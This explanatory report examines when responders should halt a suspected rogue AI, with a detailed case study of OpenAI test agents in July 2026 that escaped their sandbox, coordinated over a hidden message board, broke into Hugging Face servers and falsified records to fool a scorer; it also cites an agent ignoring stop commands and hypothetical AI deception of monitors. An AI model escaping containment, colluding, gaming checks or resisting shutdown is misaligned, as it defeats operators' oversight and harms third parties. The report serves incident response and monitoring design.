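# Deciding whether to halt a suspected rogue AI under extreme time pressure

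## What an emergency halt is and why time is short

An emergency halt is a deliberate stop to a running AI system, made at short notice because someone suspects the system has gone rogue. A rogue system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer and operator did not intend and would stop if they knew. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can stop it. A halt can range from ending one program's run to cutting the power to a data centre. A kill switch is a mechanism prepared in advance to make a halt quick. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, points out that refineries and chemical plants already rely on such mechanisms. The AI version is less mature. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI calls it "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" in *What even is an AI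 kill switch?* (Hall, Scientific American, September 2026).

The decision usually falls to a responder, the person on duty when an alarm arrives. The alarm often comes from a monitor, which is software (frequently another AI model) that checks the system's actions or written reasoning. The responder may have only minutes to decide, without knowing whether the system is out of control or the alarm is false.

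### Why there is no single plug

The core of an AI system is a model, which today is almost always a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call those strengths weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the outputs are good, and inference means running the finished model on a new request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains these basics for governments. The weights are stored as a file, which matters for a halt because anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. Once a developer has published weights for download, nobody can recall them.

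A model alone only turns input into output, so developers build a system around it. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as running code or calling online services, over many steps. The surrounding software gives the model a task, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats. No person has to be present between steps, so an agent can take many actions while its operator is still reading about the first.

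A popular model answers many people at once, so its operator loads the same weights onto many machines, often in several data centres and often on hardware that someone else owns. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of whether US authorities could stop a system by cutting its electricity, points out that a finished system can therefore run in many places too small and inconspicuous to have trained it, which makes it harder to find. An agent's effects can be even more scattered, because it may hold passwords to outside accounts or have started jobs on computers its operator doesn't know about. Those jobs can continue after the agent has stopped.

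Chips, buildings, networks and software have different owners, and Feldgoise and colleagues stress that the party with the technical means to stop a system may not be its developer. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, told Hall that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial", since it means unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do". Whether a responder faces a local or a worldwide shutdown depends partly on how far the system has spread before anyone acts.

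### Three degrees of loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This section uses RAND's definition, which is more useful to a responder because by the time the stricter one applies, the opportunity for an ordinary halt has mostly passed.

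The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the range between a nuisance and a catastrophe into three degrees of loss of control. It draws on a review of 130 works, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. The three degrees come from placing those 12 scenarios by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

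Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One coding agent wiped a production database although its instructions forbade any changes; OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, the US government's old threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though doing so requires sacrifices. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal when staff pull machines offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

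In Apollo's scheme, Stix and colleagues measured both severity and persistence by economic damage, so their chart has no place for the kind of event an emergency halt is meant for, one that is easy to stop early but would be terrible if it continued. The scheme's degrees also depend on how an event turns out, which a responder can't see at the start. A deviation and the first ten minutes of a bounded loss of control may both appear on a screen as an agent doing something its instructions ruled out.

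Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the more severe degrees of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. This finding affects how much weight a single alarm deserves, but an alarm still needs a response.

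### The four delays

Four delays separate the first wrong action from the end of the trouble. The detection delay runs from the misbehaviour to an alarm, and the attention delay from the alarm to the moment a human being looks at it. The decision delay runs from that first look to an order. The execution delay runs from the order to a stop that actually works. If *D* is the time the system needs to do damage that nobody can undo, a halt comes soon enough only when

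detection + attention + decision + execution < *D*

Take an invented case. An agent begins copying passwords at noon and needs 75 minutes, until 13:15, to spread them beyond recovery.

| Time | Event | Delay that has just ended |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent starts copying passwords | |
| 12:40 | The monitor raises an alarm | Detection, 40 minutes |
| 12:55 | The responder opens the alarm | Attention, 15 minutes |
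| 12:57 | The responder orders a halt | Decision, 2 minutes |
| 13:27 | The last copy of the agent stops | Execution, 30 minutes |

The responder decided in two minutes, which is very fast, but the halt still came twelve minutes late. Even with an instant decision, it would have been ten minutes late. Halving the detection delay would have stopped the agent at 13:07, with eight minutes to spare that the responder could have used to check whether the alarm was real. Shortening any of the three delays other than the decision itself gives the responder more time to think.

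In a small incident in February 2026, nearly all the difficulty was in carrying out the halt. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting them anyway. Screenshots that Willison (2026) described on his weblog show that she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, told the agent not to do it at 6:01, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while the deletions continued. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent within about a minute, but her only way to stop it remotely was to send it a message, which it did not act on.

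In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, most of the delay came before detection. Agents under test reached the internet on 8 July, but the company didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It began containment the next day. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning signal, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if staff meet these targets, an hour can pass before they start the pause, which itself takes time to carry out.

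A gradual loss of control can be as hard to catch as a sudden one. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes people losing control in small steps and dismissing the early signs as "glitches". A capable system might also delay its own detection and shutdown. Colgan and colleagues describe how it could feed its operator false monitoring data, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. In their illustration, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while the firm running it sees nothing wrong in its logs.

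In the fastest cases, *D* may be shorter than the time people need to make any decision. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide how to respond. For those incidents, the halt has to trigger automatically, or the system must never have the access that makes *D* so short.

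### Two ways to be wrong

A responder can err by halting a harmless system or by failing to halt a rogue one. A needless halt interrupts whatever people were using the system for, and the harm grows with how much is shut down. Ending one agent's run may lose an afternoon's work, while Gruetzemacher notes that shutting down power infrastructure could cut off life-support equipment. The harm from failing to halt a rogue system depends on what it does next.

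A responder can halt a harmless agent or leave a rogue one running, and trying to avoid one error makes the other more likely, whatever the responder's character. Suppose a monitor gives every running agent a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Harmless agents score anywhere up to 80, since some legitimate jobs look odd, and rogue agents score anywhere from 40 up, since some misbehave quietly. An operator who halts every agent at 40 or above catches all the rogue agents but also stops many harmless ones. An operator who halts only agents above 80 never stops a harmless one but leaves running every rogue agent that scores between 40 and 80. Only better evidence reduces both errors, but gathering it lengthens the decision delay, during which a rogue agent goes on working. Bengio and colleagues describe a slower version of this dilemma for governments, which risk entrenching ineffective measures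 if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

In practice, responders face more pressure not to halt than to halt. A needless halt causes immediate, visible disruption that can be blamed on someone, while a correct halt leaves little to show because the disaster did not happen. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down disrupts operations and helps competitors. False alarms make this worse. A responder who has seen many harmless alarms will probably be slower to open the next one, and Stix and colleagues fear that "crying wolf" over minor events will breed scepticism about loss of control altogether.

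### Launch warning and automated trading

Nuclear-armed states have worked under similar pressure for decades. They watch for incoming missiles with satellites and radar, and a leader who wants to fire back before the missiles land has only minutes to decide, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Sensors have given false warnings, which officers have had to assess quickly. A responder with an ambiguous alarm about an AI system is in a similar position, but the consequences of acting are very different. Nobody can call back a missile launched in error, so restraint keeps a leader's options open. An operator who pauses an AI system in error can usually restart it, so a small halt often preserves the choice of what to do next.

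Automated trading illustrates the problem of speed. Trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them, and a faulty one can do ruinous damage before its owners agree on what is wrong, so exchanges and regulators set up halts that trigger under preset rules. Gruetzemacher uses stock-market halts as a model for handling accidental loss of control, in which the harmful dynamics stop once people break the links between systems. The comparison fails for an AI system working against its operators, because it would adapt to each measure people take against it, while a broken trading program does not try to get around a halt.

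### No agreed threshold

Stock exchanges publish the price falls at which trading stops. AI had no equivalent when Somani and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025. Companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there were "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND recommended that developers write down escalation protocols and rehearse them.

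Among the proposals that followed, IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of five warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments, and level 4 widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. In the IST interview, one of the report's authors explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. Reversibility is a sensible criterion, but the scale mostly sorts patterns that build up over many incidents, for policymakers who have time to see them. A responder with one alarm and twenty minutes has no pattern to consult. Gruetzemacher's framework starts at an even later stage and doesn't cover detection or verification. Fifteen months after the RAND report, with several kill-switch proposals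 before US lawmakers, Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

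## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI's staff had seen warnings since late May. One team noticed agents breaking the rules of their environment. On-call staff later traced an alarm to the agents and advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled a security incident the following week did not know that the agents had been communicating with each other. The case was a missed alarm, which is a real emergency that raises no alarm or raises one that nobody acts on.

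### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To pass a task, an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on containment instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. All the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared service from which agents installed software packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection.

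The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to turn to forbidden methods the harder a task was and the longer they worked on it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, AI safety research organisations that OpenAI had invited to examine the agents' behaviour.

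### Late May: a team sees the message board

The trouble started during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the observation.

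A halt at this point would have meant pausing some training runs and closing the shared service for repairs. OpenAI rebuilt the same service within hours in July, so the delay would probably have lasted a few days. It would have affected experimental models that the company did not plan to release.

Closing the board in May would have helped much more than anyone could have seen at the time, because it would have removed one of the places where a later model practised what it did in July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for this new "highly persistent" model to 11 June, two weeks after the sighting. The model could read what earlier agents had left on the board. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into the systems around them, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication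 rose sharply over one training run.

### 27 June: an alarm, and a decision to carry on

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a Saturday, a security monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic search across many machines for open network connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

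Unlike the team in May, these people were responsible for responding to alarms, and they had correctly identified the test, the service and the behaviour. They seem to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI's account first mentions among the findings of the July investigation. The reason for their advice remains unknown, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they expected agents in a hacking test to probe networks, so they took the alarm as a sign that the test was working as designed. If so, they could have dismissed nearly any sign of trouble from ExploitGym for the same reason.

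Stopping the run would have lost the results of one evaluation, which OpenAI could have repeated. It would have cut short the eight days in which agents kept control of Artifactory and installed their own programs on it, but would not necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did pause its tests a week later, and agents escaped again soon after the tests resumed. A halt on 27 June would have made a lasting difference only if someone had used it to find out why the agents were communicating and how to prevent it.

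### 5 to 7 July: a pause that ended too soon

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity crashed Artifactory. While restoring it on 5 July, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that agents had installed. The same day, they took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt Artifactory went online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after staff opened the incident. OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control and reported it to the software's maker. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which would have reassured anyone watching.

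Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused some evaluations during this work and approved their restart on 7 July. Researchers then launched ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 that evening. Agents reached the public internet roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI had already halted the relevant tests, and the harm followed from the decision to restart them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the board as a side effect. The people leading the response did not know the board existed, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May.

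Each group's information supported only a limited conclusion. The sighting in May could have looked like an oddity of training, the port sweep like normal behaviour in a hacking test, and the administrator account like the result of one software flaw. Together, the three findings showed agents repeatedly finding ways out and sharing them with each other. Fixing one flaw doesn't solve that problem, because the agents can look for another, and the new runs gave thousands of them days to do so.

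Keeping the evaluations paused would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out had not yet started running. It would also have meant losing more days of testing, which was a small loss. The approval on 7 July was probably the most consequential decision in the sequence. But a longer pause would have helped only if the leaders had learned about the message board before the pause ended.

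### 8 to 13 July: the break-in

By the evening of 8 July agents had built a new message board inside Artifactory, and more than 50 were using it within hours. On 9 July the agents took control of a program that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the message board.

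At 04:38 on 11 July, agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. By 16:07 they could run their own commands on a server. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process on one machine to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among agents already established on the board, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% during 11 July.

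The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to help them deceive the test's automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

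Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so nobody made a decision about it. The company already ran monitors that read models' written reasoning, but not on these evaluations. As on 27 June, a halt would have meant losing the results of an evaluation, and the later it came, the less harm it would have prevented. Before 04:38 on 11 July, it would have protected Hugging Face entirely, and before 16:07 it would have limited the damage to leaked data. By the following morning, it could have prevented only the later thefts.

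At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, apparently by accident. They included all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents but do not know which one. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. The surviving agents collected more credentials that afternoon and copied source code early on 13 July. Losing the coordinators slowed the attack but did not end it, which is a reason to doubt that a responder could stop such a group by shutting down only its most active members.

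Hugging Face ended the break-in on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to a system in which language models sort security alerts. The company's decision was easier than OpenAI's because hacking on Hugging Face's servers could not be part of an authorised test. It still lost time because the attack ran over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

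To work out what had happened, the defenders first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines, which reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company still did not know who was behind the attack and had no way to stop the agents at their source.

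### 19 and 20 July: the alarm that worked

The remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

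Stopping the test within two and a half hours of the alert would have protected those passwords and keys, though it would again have meant losing one evaluation. OpenAI has not explained how much of the delay staff spent noticing the alert, investigating it or deciding what to do. The responders did not yet know about any link to Hugging Face, but agents were misusing accounts on a service that other agents had taken control of two weeks earlier. That alone could have justified a pause while staff investigated.

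The companies discovered the link on 20 July, almost by chance. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the source of the break-in only when they compared what they had. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

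### How the stop widened

OpenAI's first halt covered one evaluation. Over the next ten days the company extended it to a whole family of models.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | ExploitGym runs already in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs; at first, all outside network access from the research sandboxes; their use of Artifactory |
| 23 July | All work that staff had identified as using the family of internal research models |
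| 25 July | All training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more saved version from the same family, which staff had not found earlier |

Stopping the ExploitGym evaluation was a reasonable first step because it ended the activity that had caused the alarm, but it did not remove what the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found keys and code from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages. Stopping the evaluation also did not change the model's tendencies, which had developed during training and could appear in other work.

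The last entry in the table shows how hard it is to confirm that a halt is complete. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day, staff found and shut down another version from the same family, six days after reporting that all work with that family had stopped. This version had been handling little traffic, which may be why they overlooked it. A complete shutdown depends on an accurate list of running copies, made beforehand. OpenAI is now building tools that find and stop evaluations by the type of work, agent or test.

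The delay also made the eventual halt more disruptive. On 27 June, the immediate choice concerned a single evaluation run. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company describes the cost and delay to its research as significant.

### What outsiders could check

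The METR and Redwood Research investigation is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but it hardly covers the decisions OpenAI's staff made. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, which they think contain a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. They could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

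The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its response, the full extent of the damage, the events in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. As a result, the accounts of what staff knew in late May, on 27 June and on 19 July come mainly from OpenAI. The company has reasons to present its decisions at those times favourably, although much of what it disclosed is unflattering.

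The investigation had technical limits too. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in this analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records, which the agents recorded in them had produced while testing ways to hide their actions from the scorer. The ones the investigators found were small and obvious.

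OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those they noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

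*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article about two employees who emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the article, the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the company added no new security measures. If this account is right, the lack of monitoring on ExploitGym was a known risk, and the pressure to release models had weakened OpenAI's response to a warning before any agent escaped.

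Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had run another message board, besides the one in Artifactory, on a hijacked German wiki, and that the company had sent the European Commission an incident report about it. In their investigation, METR and Redwood Research did not consider whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, so their findings offer little help in estimating how often such incidents happen.

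### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI has extended it to evaluations like ExploitGym.

It would probably have noticed something, because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. One agent that declined to take part called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". Wijk and colleagues found that agents put great effort into falsifying records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

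The number of agents would also have helped. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching any one agent. If it watched 50 agents and its chances of catching each were independent, the probability of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The real probability could be lower, because agents running the same model tend to write in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss many others. Still, even a monitor that was not very sensitive could have found some sign of a group this large.

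The claim is harder to accept as a measure of how well the system would handle a new emergency. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour in old records, so they should do well on that incident. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms the system raises on ordinary tests, so outsiders can't judge whether staff would still take its alerts seriously. The company also points out that the filters on its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but those filters detect hacking and would presumably also have flagged agents that were doing the test honestly.

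The promised warning might also have come too late for another victim. Agents took over the program on Modal at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they obtained the first data from Hugging Face. A warning "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could have come before or after the Modal takeover.

Paging staff does not stop anything by itself. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would help only if responders recognise the behaviour as a problem. On 27 June, an alarm reached the on-call staff, who found the message board but advised that the test could continue.

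## How sure to be before halting

When OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alarm of 27 June 2026, a modest probability of trouble was enough to justify stopping the test, because they had so little to lose from a halt. The probability a responder needs depends on how much would be lost by halting and how much damage it would avoid. Someone has to estimate both before the emergency, because there is no time to do it during one.

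### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have long used a rule to decide when to act on a warning, and it applies equally well to a suspected rogue AI. The responder either halts the system or doesn't, and the system is either dangerous or harmless. Let *C* be the damage a halt would cause, *L* the damage it would prevent if the system is dangerous, and *p* the probability that the system is dangerous.

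| | Alarm is true | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | *C* | *C* |
| Do not halt | *L* | 0 |

A halt costs *C* either way. Carrying on costs *L* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so its average cost is *p* × *L*. Halting is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

The threshold is the ratio *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate it for Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who respond to an alarm each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total at modern prices, and a wolf would kill three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. This threshold is sensible even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms may be false.

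The example from here on is an invented company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day, where a run is one agent's work on one task. One run a day is dangerous. A real company with that rate should not be operating, but the figures keep the arithmetic easy. The monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Halting the whole service costs $2 million, and a dangerous run would do $400 million of damage if nobody stopped it. The threshold for halting is therefore 2/400, or 0.5%.

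On an average day the monitor flags 0.9 dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones, so

*p* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

The company's mistake is to consider only two options, halting its whole service and doing nothing. Given only those options, it should halt at every alarm, because the 0.9% probability is above the 0.5% threshold. Each alarm carries about $3.6 million of expected damage, while a halt costs $2 million. But that policy would mean about 100 halts a day, or one every 14 minutes, and customers would in effect have no service.

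### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand can still be wrong in 99% of its alarms if dangerous runs are rare enough. There are then so many harmless runs that the few it flags outnumber all the dangerous ones. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare dangerous runs are.

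*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. It considers a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent events raises about 100 false alarms a day, so even if it catches both break-ins, only 2% of its alarms are true. For two-thirds to be true, it could flag only about one innocent event in 100,000. Catching more of the break-ins makes little difference. Likewise, at the invented company, a monitor that caught every dangerous run would raise *p* only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while one that flagged a tenth as many harmless runs would raise it to about 8%.

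Published figures therefore need careful reading. A "false alarm rate" may mean the share of harmless runs that a monitor flags (0.1% in the example) or the share of alarms that are false (99%). Laboratory tests also tend to include far more bad behaviour than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector whose flags were 97% to 99% correct in a test where 87% of the runs were failures. When the researchers set it to flag 5% of successful runs, it caught 58% of failures. At that setting, only 38% of its flags would be correct if about 5% of runs failed, and 10% if about 1% did.

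*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, includes the same calculation. When 8% of runs were rogue, 60% of the best monitor's alerts were correct, compared with 9% for a monitor that looked for fixed patterns. But 8% is still a very high rate of rogue runs. At the invented company, where they are much rarer, the best monitor would raise nearly 6,000 false alarms for each true one.

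In recent tests, AI monitors caught anywhere from about a third of unfamiliar failures, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), to 95% of rogue runs, in *StepShield*. They wrongly flagged roughly 0.5% to 6% of harmless cases.

### How good the numbers are

The share of harmless runs that a monitor flags is the easiest number to estimate. Nearly all alarms are false, so an operator can divide the number of alarms by the number of runs and get a good estimate within a day. To measure the catch rate, staff have to plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor finds. The result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to plant. The base rate, here one dangerous run in 100,000, is usually a guess.

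An operator can estimate *C* from past outages, adding customers' lost work and the time needed to restart. Even *C* is harder to estimate for research than for a public service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the length of one halt, and OpenAI has called the cost of its pauses significant, but neither gives a value for *C*.

*L* is the least certain quantity. It covers only the damage that the halt would prevent, so it leaves out harm already done and harm that would continue after the system stopped. It can range from almost nothing to a catastrophe. Even the mildest of Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control includes damage of up to $1.4 billion.

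Because the threshold is a ratio, a tenfold error in *L* moves it tenfold. If a dangerous run would do $40 million of damage instead of $400 million, the threshold rises to 5% and the company should ignore the alarm. If the damage would be $4 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%. A probability of 0.9% against a threshold of 0.5% is therefore too close to give the company much guidance. The rule is much more useful when *p* is far above or far below the threshold, because the decision is then the same under any plausible estimate.

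### Stopping one run first

Ending a single run is far cheaper than halting the service. Suppose it costs the company $1,000 in lost work and staff time and would avoid the same $400 million of damage. The threshold for ending the run is then 0.00025%, and an alarm's 0.9% chance of being true is more than 3,000 times that. Stopping every flagged run costs about $100,000 a day, a twentieth of the cost of one full halt. The responder or software can stop these runs without knowing whether the alarm is real.

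A wider halt then prevents less additional damage. Suppose that stopping the run prevents 90% of the damage, and the remaining 10% comes from jobs the agent has already started elsewhere. Halting the whole service can avoid at most another $40 million, so its threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%. The first alarm, at 0.9%, no longer justifies the wider halt. The general principle is to compare the cost of a wider halt only with the damage that the narrower one would not prevent. A later section applies this principle to the full range of measures.

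Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses an even smaller halt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each risky action before the agent takes it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After a false alarm, the agent has to retry once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. Anthropic designed this mainly for agents that overstep or misunderstand their instructions, and still advises careful human review where the agent can affect critical infrastructure.

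### Adding a second check

To decide whether to halt more than the single run, the company needs better evidence. Suppose a second monitor examines every flagged run. It catches 80% of dangerous runs, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Of the 0.9 true alarms a day, it confirms 0.72. Of the 100 false ones, it confirms one. The probability that a confirmed alarm is true is

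*p* = 0.72 / (0.72 + 1) ≈ 42%

| What the monitors have found | Probability that the run is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.0001% |
| First monitor raises an alarm | 0.9% |
| First raises an alarm, second clears it | 0.2% |
| Both raise an alarm | 42% |

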